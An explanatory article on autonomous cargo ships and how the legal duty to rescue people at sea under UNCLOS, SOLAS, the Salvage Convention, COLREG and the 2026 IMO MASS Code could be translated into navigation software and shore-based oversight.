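# Encoding maritime ethics and the duty to save life at sea in the decision algorithms of autonomous ships

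## Autonomous ships and the decisions that affect human life

An autonomous ship does some or all of its own navigating. It senses the water and the traffic around it, works out a course and steers it, with less human help than an ordinary ship needs, or none. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international shipping, calls this a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. When it announced the MASS Code, its first safety code for these ships, IMO (2026) defined a MASS broadly as a ship capable of operating with varying levels of independence from human interaction. The definition can cover both a fully crewed container ship with some automated functions and a ship with nobody aboard whose software makes every decision.

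Seafarers must not run down fishing boats, must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, and must limit the harm they do to the sea. These duties developed on the assumption that a person on the bridge could see a flare, understand it and order a boat into the water. When software navigates, either someone has to write the duties into it or a person ashore has to meet them remotely, and neither is straightforward.

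### From a full crew to nobody aboard

The IMO proposed a scale of four degrees of autonomy in 2018, and writers on the subject still use it. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, describes a degree-one ship as having seafarers aboard and automated systems to assist them. At degree two, people operate the ship remotely with seafarers still aboard, and at degree three they do so with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's own systems determine what it does.

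The scale combines two separate questions, who makes the decisions and where the people are. A ship whose software chooses every manoeuvre while a crew watches from the bridge does not clearly fit any degree. A ship can also change degree during a voyage. GAO's *Commercial Autonomous Ships*, a 2024 report from the auditors of the US Congress, gives the example of a ship that runs by itself in open water but has help from its crew when entering or leaving port. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the Korean firm Avikus and its partners are studying when the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could be left empty on the open ocean, which depends partly on how fast the crew could get back to it.

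An autonomous ship's ability to rescue people depends a good deal on which crew members are absent from its operation. A ship with no crew aboard may detect a swimmer but be unable to pull him out, while a fully crewed ship may pass him if its software doesn't stop and the crew are asleep.

### What is sailing in late 2026

Most of the well-known autonomous cargo ships still have people on them. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which its owner ordered as a crewless vessel, carries fertilizer along an 11-mile coastal route with three crew members aboard (Bowman, 2026, *The Long Road to Autonomous Cargo Shipping*). Nearly a year and a half after the ship entered service, its project leader hoped it would sail without a crew within two years (Maritime Danmark, *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*, "Yara Birkeland still sails with a crew"), but that date has passed.

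*Marit*, an electric cargo ship on the Oslofjord, has two people aboard while it awaits final approval, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute and a partner in the project, adds that three ships now run with their chief engineer ashore, and that the project aims to move the navigator ashore next, then the captain. The change has been gradual. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval to supervise one vessel from shore in July 2025, two in October, and a three-vessel trial in February 2026, with bridge teams still aboard.

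Japan has gone further in approving the software. By March 2026, four ships had passed government inspection, including a passenger ferry and a roll-on roll-off ship that makes a 1,600-kilometre round trip, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The foundation, which leads the programme, describes them as "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars, which means they can navigate without human intervention within a designated area and under certain conditions. The ships still carry crews. The shipping company NYK (2026) explains that the second of two inspections permits a ship to operate "with onboard crew only", meaning without the system's developers standing by. On the ferry, the crew can override the system manually.

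Small working craft have moved to uncrewed operation ahead of cargo ships. *Reach Remote 1*, for example, is a 24-metre vessel that inspects offshore gas infrastructure with nobody aboard. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls it "fully autonomous", while OE Digital's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* reports that its Norwegian permit is for remote operation, which puts a person ashore in control. The difference matters to anyone who needs the vessel's help, because it affects whether a person or software decides how to respond.

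There seems to be no published worldwide count of cargo ships that sail with nobody aboard. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* cites a consultancy's count of 825 autonomous craft, but that figure covers designs and prototypes on offer and includes underwater vehicles. The number of crewless cargo ships is presumably very small, since MarineLink still treats an ocean crossing without a crew as a longer-term challenge, but it may not be zero. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits the Chinese ship *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage, though that description doesn't establish whether anyone was on board. Saudi Arabia wants self-navigating ships in its waters by the end of 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi Arabia wants autonomous ships in its waters* (2026), about four years before binding global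 rules are due.

### The parts of the system

An autonomous ship detects vessels and coastlines in the dark with radar, and uses visible-light and infrared cameras to help tell objects apart. Satellite positioning gives the ship's own location. The ship also receives data from the automatic identification system (AIS), in which larger ships use radio transponders to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, but many small boats do not carry these transponders.

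The autonomous navigation system is the software and computing that turns this picture into steering, so it can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. On the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, three manufacturers each developed a collision-avoidance function and refined the functions against one another, according to Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry*. Separate functions control the hull when the ship docks or turns abruptly.

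The ship communicates by satellite, or by radio and mobile networks near the coast, with a remote operations centre ashore, where people can operate some or all of its functions. The Master, who is legally in command, may also be ashore. National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* notes that the MASS Code keeps a human Master responsible at all times, aboard or not.

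The way operators in a shore control centre divide their attention directly affects rescue. In the Norwegian system that SINTEF describes, the crew ashore normally sees only the most critical information, so that it can monitor several ships. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches the screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. This is reasonable for engine faults, which trigger alarms. But a flare on the horizon triggers an alarm only if the software can recognise it, and an operator watching three ships may never look at the camera that shows it.

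Designers also have to decide what an autonomous ship does when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, the set of stated capabilities and limits within which it has approval to operate. When this happens, for example because the link has failed or fog has obscured the cameras' view, the ship enters a fallback state fixed in advance, such as slowing down or holding position.

### Perceiving, predicting, choosing, acting

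The navigation software repeats a cycle that begins with perception. It merges radar echoes, images and AIS reports into one track for each object and tries to classify it.

The next step is to predict how close two ships will come. The simplest method assumes that both hold their course and speed. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. The ships are closest after a time t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², when the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose one ship heads north at 12 knots, and another, 3 nautical miles to the east of it and 4 to the north, heads west at 10 knots. Then **r** = (3, 4) and **v** = (−10, −12), which gives t = 78/244 of an hour, or about 19 minutes, and a closest distance of about a quarter of a nautical mile, which is uncomfortably close for two large ships.

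To choose a manoeuvre, the software lists the possibilities (stay on course, turn 30 degrees to starboard, slow down), discards those that would put the ship aground or break some other fixed limit, and ranks the rest. Many systems rank them with a cost function, a formula that gives each manoeuvre a number, and choose the one with the lowest. The software then sends orders to the rudder and engines. A loaded ship responds slowly, and the software starts the cycle again while the ship is still turning.

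The ethics of an autonomous ship depend on how it detects people as well as on how it chooses its actions. Radar software filters out echoes from waves, and a human head in the water returns an echo only slightly stronger than a wave's. If the filter removes that echo, no later step will take the person's life into account, however humane its cost function. Whoever set the filter made a life-and-death decision, perhaps years earlier and perhaps without realizing it.

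### Give-way and stand-on

Ships follow common rules for avoiding one another, the international collision regulations of 1972 (COLREG). When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. In the example above, the northbound ship is the give-way vessel, and its natural move is an early, obvious turn to starboard that takes it behind the other. The westbound ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed so that the northbound ship can predict where it will be.

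The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone cannot prevent a collision. An overtaking ship gives way to the ship it overtakes. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. A power-driven ship ordinarily keeps clear of sailing boats, vessels engaged in fishing and vessels that cannot manoeuvre properly. When fog hides two ships from each other's sight, neither has the right to stand on.

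COLREG's collision-avoidance rules don't specify distances. They require action "in ample time" and passing "at a safe distance", and leave the rest to good seamanship, so somebody has to choose the numbers that the software needs. The rules are also written for vessels and, apart from the general requirement of seamanlike care, don't cover an encounter with a swimmer.

### How a call for help reaches a ship

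A person in distress is in grave and imminent danger and needs immediate help. A ship can learn of the distress in several ways, some of which a computer can handle far better than others.

With digital selective calling, someone on the endangered vessel presses a button and the radio sends a short data message containing the vessel's identity number and, if the set has them, its position and the time. Radios within range sound an alarm. A spoken call normally follows, opening with the word "Mayday" three times. An emergency beacon works over longer distances. It may float free as a ship sinks, and it transmits to satellites, which pass the signal through ground stations to a rescue coordination centre ashore. The centre then alerts nearby ships, including any that are over the horizon from the casualty. Some survival craft also carry transponders that show up as a row of dots on a passing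 ship's radar.

Other signals are designed only for human senses. A red parachute rocket burns for about 40 seconds and a hand flare for about a minute. COLREG's list of distress signals includes orange smoke and a person slowly raising and lowering outstretched arms. Someone who has fallen overboard may be able to signal only by shouting.

A computer can easily read a digital distress call, though some calls will be false alerts, but speech and other sounds are harder to interpret. The Maritime Executive reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate audible sounds or voice calls on VHF, the short-range marine radio, and that the MASS Code, based on a February draft, sets no specific standard for doing so. A remote operator can listen instead if the link carries the sound and the operator is paying attention. This limitation most affects people in dinghies and small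 fishing boats, who are the most likely to have neither a beacon nor a digital radio.

### Three decisions with a moral side

Avoiding harm to others is the most familiar of these decisions, and COLREG covers much of it. But removing the crew changes who bears the risk. An officer who cuts across a fishing boat's bow endangers his own shipmates as well as the fishermen, while a crewless ship that does so puts only the fishermen's lives at risk. A designer who counts only damage to the ship and its cargo therefore leaves out everyone in danger.

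Rescue demands more of a ship than avoiding collisions, because the ship must leave its route and lose time and fuel for people to whom its owner has no commercial obligation. It is best divided into recognising distress, deciding to respond and carrying out the response, since a ship can fail at any one of these while managing the others. Recognition depends on sensors and software. The software, an operator or the Master may make the decision, which includes judging whether another ship is nearer or better able to help. Carrying out the response takes equipment and, on ships as now built, people to lower a boat or a net, haul in anyone too cold to climb, and care for survivors until they reach a place of safety, where the rescue ends. A ship that cannot lift anyone from the water should still be able to recognise distress, because it may be able to relay the call, light the scene or shelter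 a raft from the wind.

The duty to limit damage to the sea affects routing, speed and the handling of emergencies. A ship can slow down where whales gather or keep away from a reef. This duty sometimes conflicts with the others. A hard turn that spares a small boat could run a tanker aground, and a detour to a liferaft burns fuel. Few people would hesitate to burn the fuel, but someone has to program that priority into the software.

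### What different kinds of evidence can show

Treaty texts establish who has a duty and in what terms. The older ones were written with crewed ships in mind, and engineers can't use treaties to determine whether a camera will detect a lifejacket. Legal and philosophical arguments are needed where the wording doesn't settle a question, such as whether a duty laid on a Master still binds when the Master works in an office. A good argument can reveal an inconsistency or a bad excuse, but it can't be used to estimate how often the hard case will occur.

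Formal models express a duty mathematically, which makes it possible to prove that a set of rules never demands two incompatible things, or that a given ranking always puts life before cargo. The proof holds only within the model, where the person in the water has usually already been detected. Simulations test the software in thousands of encounters. Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, argues in *MASS Momentum* that traditional testing alone cannot capture everything a system may meet at sea, and that simulation can cover rare events too dangerous to stage. That is right, but a simulation includes only the dangers that someone thought to add.

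Trials at sea expose a system to real waves, glare and sensor faults, but in small numbers and usually in waters that the organisers chose. Their headline figures need careful reading. The Japanese roll-on roll-off ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2* achieved an average operational rate of 96 percent in its first tests, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026). This suggests that the system was working for most of the passage. It does not show whether the system would have noticed a man overboard, and the difficult moments may well have occurred in the remaining 4 percent.

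Studies of people measure how quickly a remote operator understands a situation, or whom the public thinks a ship should save. Volunteers in a laboratory know that nobody will drown, which probably affects both their speed and their moral choices. These studies can show what volunteers would do, but even if most of them would sail past a raft, a ship would still have a duty to save the people on it.

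## Treaty texts: what the duty to save life requires

Four overlapping treaties set out the duty to rescue people at sea. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982) states the duty most generally, and SOLAS states it in the most detail. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage keeps an older, shorter wording, and the 1979 International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue defines several terms that the others use. A programmer who treated these texts as a specification would look in each clause for the event that triggers the duty, the act that must follow, and the circumstances that excuse the ship or end its obligation. Some of these would be easy to code. Others depend on words such as "reasonably" and "serious", which an experienced person can apply well enough but which don't specify anything that software can compute.

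### Origins

In *Scaramanga v. Stamp* (1880), English judges had to decide who bears the loss when a ship leaves its route to help another. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight?* cites the case as one of the earliest mentions of assistance at sea. Chief Justice Cockburn held that the law should not penalise someone for giving assistance, for example when it delays a cargo. This protection covered saving life but not saving property alone. The ship had taken a disabled vessel in tow for a fee, then ran aground and lost its cargo. Its owner had to pay for the cargo because the captain could have rescued the disabled vessel's crew without towing it.

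Cockburn's rule permitted rescue but did not require it. Article 11 of the 1910 Salvage Convention, written before marine radar existed, made rescue a duty owed to everybody found at sea in danger of being lost, "even though an enemy". The duty in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas draws on that article and on the 1948 version of SOLAS. UNCLOS repeats the 1958 wording almost exactly, including the phrase "in danger of being lost".

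### Who owes the duty

The treaties place the duty on states and Masters, not on ships. Under Article 98 of UNCLOS, every state must require the Master of a ship flying its flag to help people in danger at sea. In *The Duty to Render Assistance at Sea under International Law*, Heidar (2018), a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, points out that this obligation falls on the flag state, so it binds the Master through that state's own law. He also reads the duty to cover every kind of vessel in every part of the sea, although Article 98 appears in the rules for the high seas. SOLAS and the Salvage Convention impose the duty on the Master directly.

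The SOLAS chapter on navigation applies to all ships on all voyages, except government ships on non-commercial service and vessels confined to the Great Lakes, according to IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002). Its definition of "all ships" includes any craft, whatever its type or purpose, so small craft such as a 24-metre survey vessel have no general exemption for their size.

UNCLOS doesn't expressly require the Master to be aboard. Article 94 requires each ship to have charts and instruments "on board", but requires the ship only to be "in the charge of" a qualified Master and officers. This wording leaves some room for a Master ashore, though the drafters are unlikely to have had one in mind. Whether a ship with no crew owes the full duty to save life is legally debatable.

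Article 10 of the Salvage Convention adds that the owner incurs no liability when the Master breaches the duty. On an ordinary ship this is understandable, since the owner is usually elsewhere when the Master decides to sail past. But the owner of an autonomous ship may have chosen the cameras and approved the settings that determine whether anyone learns of a person in the water. Even then, the breach under Article 10 is the Master's. A state could make the owner liable for a separate failure, such as sending out a ship without the equipment it needs, but it would have to write that rule itself.

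### Finding someone, and hearing of someone

Article 98 distinguishes two situations that call for different software. Under paragraph 1(a), the master must render assistance to any person "found at sea in danger of being lost". Under paragraph 1(b), a master who learns that persons in distress need assistance must go to their rescue "with all possible speed", so far as such action "may reasonably be expected of him".

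The words about reasonable expectation appear only in 1(b). A master who comes across a swimmer can decline to help only if helping would put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger. A master who hears of a swimmer 300 miles away can also argue that nobody could reasonably expect the detour. If a designer applies the reasonableness test to both situations, the ship could refuse to help a swimmer it has come across on grounds that the text doesn't allow.

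Halog reads the required acts differently too. Rendering assistance means contributing to a rescue in some way. Proceeding to the rescue means getting people onto the ship, giving them food, water and medical treatment, and taking them to a place of safety. Taken strictly, this reading would oddly have the Master owe more to people over the horizon than to someone alongside. It makes more sense to treat assistance under 1(a) as including rescue whenever the ship can manage one.

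According to Halog, a person is "in danger of being lost" when an experienced sailor would have reasonable grounds to expect a loss of life. A kayaker two miles from shore in February, with the wind blowing offshore, may be dying but could look nearly identical on camera to one enjoying a calm June afternoon. To distinguish them, the software would need the water temperature, the wind and the kayaker's movements, and someone would still have to decide which combinations count as danger.

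The Search and Rescue Convention is more useful here, though its definitions are for rescue coordination centres. A "distress phase" exists when there is reasonable certainty that someone faces grave and imminent danger and needs immediate assistance. Two earlier phases cover weaker evidence, and the first, the uncertainty phase, can apply when a boat is overdue. The operating rules also let a centre treat a case as distress when failed attempts at contact indicate only that distress is probable, which is a lower standard than reasonable certainty. So the text contains no single probability that a designer could copy into a classifier. A designer could avoid relying on one, because a centre that receives information about an emergency must evaluate it and determine the phase. If a ship's classifier gives a 40 percent probability that an object is a person, the ship could report the sighting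 at once and slow down while the centre makes inquiries. If nobody else is near, the person may die while the ship waits for the answer.

Article 98(1)(c) requires the master, after a collision, to help the other ship and the people on it and, where possible, to give them the name, port of registry and next port of the master's own ship. Transmitting those details is easy to automate. Detecting the collision may be harder, because a large ship can run down a wooden fishing boat with very little shock to its own hull.

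### Answering a distress call under SOLAS

SOLAS regulation V/33 sets out the procedure. *SOLAS V regulations for pleasure vessels*, a guide from Britain's Royal Yachting Association, reproduces its first five paragraphs. If the Master of a ship at sea receives information "from any source" that people are in distress, and the ship is in a position to help, the Master must go to their assistance with all speed. If possible, the Master must also tell them or the search and rescue service that the ship is coming.

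The duty to assist used to arise only when the Master received "a signal" that a ship, an aircraft or one of their survival craft was in distress. A schedule to South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) preserves this earlier wording. Governments replaced "a signal" with "information" through IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004). They also made the duty apply whatever the nationality or status of the people in distress and however they came to be there.

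This change matters for a ship that navigates by sensors. Software can wait for a signal, which is a distinct event, but information can be just a row of pixels. Suppose that a camera records a red flare, but the software fails to classify it and nobody looks at the image until a week later. It is unclear from the regulation whether the Master "received" information that night. An officer who missed the flare because he wasn't watching could at least be charged with keeping a poor lookout.

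To comply with "all speed" in practice, the software needs the earliest arrival time that safe navigation allows. The phrase can't mean full engine power regardless of conditions, because COLREG separately requires a safe speed, and a ship hurrying through fog towards one casualty could easily cause another.

### Grounds for not going

Under V/33 a ship need not go to assist if it is unable to, or if in the special circumstances going seems "unreasonable or unnecessary". Inability is partly a matter of fact, such as a dead engine or water too shallow for the hull. The other two grounds are matters of opinion. The older text clearly made that opinion the Master's ("he ... considers"), but in the current English text the grammatical subject of "considers" is the ship. An advocate for autonomous decision-making could cite this wording only as weak support for handing the judgement to software,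 because the next words still require the Master to record the reason.

Whether a detour is reasonable depends on what other ships are available as well as on distance. Halog gives the example of people several days away with other vessels much closer, where nobody could reasonably expect the distant ship to divert. If it were the only ship available, the answer might change. A rule that compares arrival times and what each available ship can do on arrival would therefore be better than a fixed distance cut-off, though a human would still need to decide when the only candidate is very far away. A cut-off of 720 nautical miles, which is two days' sailing at 15 knots, would exclude any ship beyond that distance even if no other ship could help.

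"Serious danger" needs both a probability and a measure of harm, and the treaties contain neither. They also differ on who or what must be in danger. UNCLOS excuses the Master where there is serious danger to "the ship, the crew or the passengers", any one of which is enough. Article 10 of the Salvage Convention refers to serious danger to the "vessel and persons thereon". A program that took "and" literally would require both to be in danger, so a ship with nobody aboard could never use the exception. A court would probably not read the article that literally, but a programmer has to choose "and" or "or".

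### How the duty ends

Paragraph 2 of V/33 lets the Master of the ship in distress, or the search and rescue service, requisition whichever answering ships seem best able to help. Those ships must continue with all speed. The others are free to leave once they learn all three of these facts: they have not been chosen, at least one other ship has, and that ship is complying.

Suppose a ship making 16 knots is 40 nautical miles from a sinking yacht and would take two and a half hours to reach it. A second ship, 10 miles from the yacht, could get there in 50 minutes at 12 knots. The second ship's position on the AIS display doesn't release the first ship from its duty, so the first ship shouldn't be programmed to resume its voyage on that basis. The second ship may not have heard the call, or may be unable to lower a boat. The Master of the first ship may judge the trip unnecessary, but that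 is a separate ground for not going and requires an entry in the log.

The duty also ends, even for a requisitioned ship, when the people in distress, the rescue service or the Master of another ship that has reached them reports that assistance is no longer needed. Software can check for such a message if it can establish who sent it. Under the Search and Rescue Convention, a search should continue, when practicable, until all reasonable hope of rescuing survivors has passed. A coordination centre normally decides when to stop, so one of the hardest judgements is not left to the ship.

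The Convention defines rescue as retrieving people, meeting their initial medical or other needs, and delivering them to a place of safety. Governments must arrange to land them with as little further deviation from the ship's voyage as possible. While they are aboard, the Master must treat them with humanity, "within the capabilities and limitations of the ship", a requirement that governments added in the 2004 resolution. SOLAS also requires every ship to have a ship-specific plan for recovering people from the water, as Halog notes. For practical detail, IMO's *Documents of relevance to SAR* lists 2012 guidelines for preparing those plans and a 2001 procedure for ships that receive a digital distress alert.

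### The duty to record a refusal

When a ship does not go to the aid of people in distress, the Master must enter the reason in the log-book, taking into account IMO's recommendation to inform the search and rescue service. The entry allows others to challenge the decision. An autonomous ship can record far more than an officer could write down, including every radar track and every manoeuvre the software considered. But a record that the software assigned a penalty of 0.83 to turning back and 0.79 to carrying on does not contain a reason in the sense of V/33. The log should identify the ground for not going, the facts behind it, and the person or program that decided.

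Even a perfectly kept log covers only the distress calls that the ship received and declined. If the ship never recognised a flare, it would have no refusal to record, and an investigator would need the raw sensor data to discover that anyone had asked for help.

### The conditions in a table

| Clause | Trigger | Required act | Exception or release | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS 98(1)(a) | Finding a person in danger of being lost | Render assistance | Serious danger to ship, crew or passengers | Measurable: position. Judgement: both kinds of danger. Person aboard: crew, passengers |
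| UNCLOS 98(1)(b) | Learning that persons in distress need help | Go to the rescue with all possible speed | As above, or more than one could reasonably expect | Measurable: distance, speed, arrival time. Judgement: "reasonably", "serious". Person aboard: crew, passengers |
| UNCLOS 98(1)(c) | A collision | Help the other ship and its people; identify one's own ship | Serious danger; identification only where possible | Measurable: impact, ship's details. Judgement: what help they need |
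| Salvage Convention 10(1) | A person in danger of being lost at sea | Render assistance | Serious danger to vessel and persons on it | Judgement: both kinds of danger. Person aboard: "persons thereon" |
| SOLAS V/33, para. 1 | Information from any source about persons in distress, if the ship is in a position to help | Go with all speed; tell them or the rescue service if possible | Inability; going seems unreasonable or unnecessary | Measurable: speed, sending of message. Judgement: ability (in part), the other two grounds |
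| SOLAS V/33, para. 1 | Not going | Log the reason; inform the rescue service, as IMO recommends | None | Measurable: entry, time, message. Judgement: whether the reason is adequate |
| SOLAS V/33, para. 2 | Requisition | Continue with all speed | News from a listed source that the need has passed | Measurable: message, course, speed. Judgement: "best able", which others decide |
| SOLAS V/33, para. 3 | News that another ship, and not one's own, has been requisitioned and is complying | None; the duty ends | Not applicable | Measurable: messages, the other ship's track. Judgement: whether it is complying |
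| SOLAS V/33, para. 4 | News from a listed source that the need has passed | None; the duty ends | Not applicable | Measurable: message and sender |
| SOLAS V/33, para. 6 | Survivors aboard | Treat them with humanity | Limits of the ship | Judgement: "humanity". Person aboard: the survivors and, in practice, someone to care for them |
| Search and Rescue Convention 2.1.1 (binds states) | Information that a person is, or appears to be, in distress | Take urgent steps to ensure assistance | None stated in the sentence | Measurable: time of response. Judgement: "appears to be", "necessary" |

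Whether the ship sets out depends on judgement, while the measurable conditions mostly govern the journey and the ship's release from it. A navigation system could therefore carry out much of V/33 reliably once a person has made the first decision. That person needs to be reachable in time and to know what the ship's sensors have detected.

### Good seamanship and departing from the rules

Rule 2 of COLREG covers circumstances that the drafters couldn't list. Under Rule 2(a), obeying the other rules doesn't excuse a ship, its owner, Master or crew for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. Rule 2(b) requires anyone applying the rules to have due regard to all dangers of navigation and collision and to any special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make it necessary to depart from the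 rules to avoid immediate danger.

Rule 2(a) adds to a ship's obligations, and Rule 2(b) permits exceptions. Suppose two power-driven ships are meeting head-on, so each should turn to starboard, but one has a liferaft close on its starboard side. If that ship turns into the raft, it has followed the head-on rule but failed in ordinary seamanship. This doesn't automatically permit it to turn to port, across the path the other ship is about to take. If slowing or stopping would keep it clear of both the raft and the other ship, it doesn't need to depart from the rules. A program that invoked Rule 2(b) would therefore need to establish that the danger was immediate and that no manoeuvre within the rules would avoid it.

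Courts use the ordinary seaman as a standard for judging fault after a collision. Ogg (2018), in *Roboethics and the Collision Regulations*, describes the specific rules as the objective part of the assessment and good seamanship as the more subjective part. Ogg, who has investigated a fatal collision for a ship's owners and insurers, calls the assessment essentially a comparison of human behaviour. He argues that a machine can't be negligent, because it has no state of mind, but that courts can and should measure its conduct against the regulations and treat a deviation as equivalent to navigational fault. This works for a give-way ship that failed to give way, but it is less satisfactory for good seamanship, because autonomous ships have no body of ordinary practice yet. Until they do, a court would probably compare the machine with a competent officer, even if the machine had better night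 vision than any officer and worse hearing.

### The Master's freedom of judgement

Commercial pressure is the obvious threat to all of these duties, because a charterer paying by the day doesn't want the ship to turn back for a doubtful flare. SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which governments added in the 2004 resolution, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" to prevent or restrict the Master from taking or executing any decision that, in the Master's professional judgment, is necessary for the safety of life at sea and the protection of the marine environment.

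On a crewed ship, a breach would usually be an order or a threat, but on an autonomous ship it could be a setting. If the company limits detours to 30 minutes and the Master can't lift the limit, the company has restricted the Master's decision before anyone is in distress. "Any other person" seems wide enough to cover a software supplier who locks the setting. The text also covers "executing" a decision, which a Master ashore can't do if he or she decides to turn the ship but has no working command to turn it.

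V/34-1 protects the professional judgement of a human Master, but not a program's output. A company may adjust its software as it likes, within the other rules, as long as the Master can overrule the result. This is the closest these treaties come to requiring a design that includes an override. An override does little good, though, if the Master doesn't know there is something to overrule.

### When life, the environment and property conflict

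MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, restricts or forbids the discharge of oil, chemicals, sewage and garbage. Each of these rules has an exception for discharges necessary to secure the safety of a ship or to save life at sea. Seamen used to pour oil on the water to calm breaking waves around a lifeboat, and a Master could still do so under the exception if there were no other way to save the people in it. If the ship could shelter the boat with its hull instead, the oil would not be necessary and the exception would not apply.

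The rescue duty also supports the same order. Article 98 excuses a Master when a rescue would seriously endanger the ship or the people on it, but doesn't mention danger to the sea. The Master of a loaded tanker that would have to cross a reef to reach a raft could cite serious danger to the ship, or the special circumstances in V/33, but the extra fuel and exhaust of a detour would be no excuse. The treaties don't list delay or lost profit as grounds for refusing either, though an extreme detour may be more than anyone could reasonably expect.

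The texts do much less to rank the environment against property. MARPOL's exception covers the safety of a ship as well as human life, so a Master may discharge oil to save the ship even when nobody's life depends on it. The Salvage Convention gives the environment somewhat more weight. Article 8 requires both the salvor and the owner of the vessel in danger to take due care to prevent or minimise damage to the environment. Under Article 13, the criteria for the salvor's reward include protection of the environment, the value of the saved property and the skill shown in saving life, and the order in which they are listed expressly carries no weight.

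Salvors ordinarily earn nothing if they save nothing, but Article 14 makes an exception for ships that threaten the environment. Suppose a salvor spends $2 million on a leaking tanker but earns a reward of only $500,000 because little of the ship survives. The owner must pay the remaining $1.5 million of the salvor's expenses. If the work reduced the environmental damage, a tribunal may raise the salvor's total to $2.6 million, or to $4 million in a strong case. Someone who saves only lives gets no such payment. Under Article 16, the people rescued owe nothing, and their rescuer can claim only a fair share of what another salvor earns for saving property or protecting the environment in the same accident. The rule is humane because people in danger should not have to negotiate a price for their rescue. But a designer who used salvage payments to set the weights in a cost function would give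 human life a value close to zero, when the duty to rescue demands the opposite.

The priority of life has one large exception. UNCLOS excuses the master from a rescue that would seriously endanger the ship, even if the people in the water will certainly die. Article 113, on submarine cables, similarly favours one's own side. It excuses people who break a cable while saving "their lives or their ships" after taking all necessary precautions. Read literally, this doesn't cover a crew whose anchor breaks a cable while they are helping strangers on a raft, although the offence also requires intent or culpable negligence.

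The treaties thus do not impose a strict lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of property damage could outweigh any difference in the chance of saving a life. The exception for danger to the ship was easy to defend while every ship had a crew, because losing the ship usually meant risking the people on it. When no one is aboard, the same exception allows a Master to let someone drown in order to protect the ship and its cargo.

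## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

Governments wrote the rescue treaties for ships with crews, and in May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a supplement for ships that may have none, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The adopting resolution, MSC.595(111), invites governments to implement the Code from 1 July 2026. The Code isn't mandatory, so nearly every provision uses the word "should". SOLAS and COLREG still apply to an autonomous ship, and the preamble says the ship's use must conform to UNCLOS, so the Code can't release a Master from the duty to go to people in distress. In practice, the Code matters for approval, because designers can build to its provisions and flag states can check a ship against them before it sails.

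### Which ships it covers

The Code applies to cargo ships within chapter I of SOLAS, which in practice means those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. A ship falls within the Code only if autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces something the crew would otherwise do, so more automation alone isn't enough. The flag state's government (the "Administration") must also consider it impracticable or insufficient for the ship to rely on the existing rules, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the same design.

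Several of the best-known autonomous vessels fall outside these limits. *Olympia Dream Seto* carries passengers, *Yara Birkeland* stays on the Norwegian coast, and *Reach Remote 1* is far below the minimum size. Their governments can still use the Code as a model, and the resolution invites them to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable". This is a weak provision for small craft, the ones already operating without anyone aboard.

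The Code applies function by function and does not use the IMO's earlier scale of four degrees of autonomy. For each phase of the voyage, the ship's papers should list who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and whether they are aboard or ashore. This suits a ship whose level of autonomy changes during a voyage.

### Goals, functional requirements and expected performances

Parts I and II contain definitions and general principles for every ship under the Code. Part III has nine chapters on particular functions, such as navigation, connectivity and search and rescue, and each starts with a goal. Functional requirements describe what the ship must be able to do to meet the goal, and expected performances make some of them more specific. In the fire chapter, for example, the goal is effective fire-safety systems. One functional requirement is a means to detect, confirm and locate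 a fire, and one of its expected performances is that detection and confirmation should be independent of each other.

A ship can meet a functional requirement in two ways. Its design can satisfy all the expected performances attached to that requirement, or some or all of the design can comply with existing IMO rules, with any remainder satisfying the relevant expected performances. This lets engineers choose their equipment, which is sensible while the technology is changing, but it also leaves a good deal undefined. Halog describes expected performances as stating a function in quantitative terms, but those for search and rescue contain no numbers.

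Chapters in part III should apply in full, but the Administration can agree to waive one during approval, depending on the ship's functions and its concept of operations (the document that describes its characteristics and intended use). Waiving the search and rescue chapter would be reasonable for a fully crewed ship that only has its engines monitored from shore. The text does not rule out the same waiver for a crewless ship, where it would remove the Code's only provisions on rescue equipment. The Master would still have the duty under SOLAS V/33, but might have no means of carrying it out.

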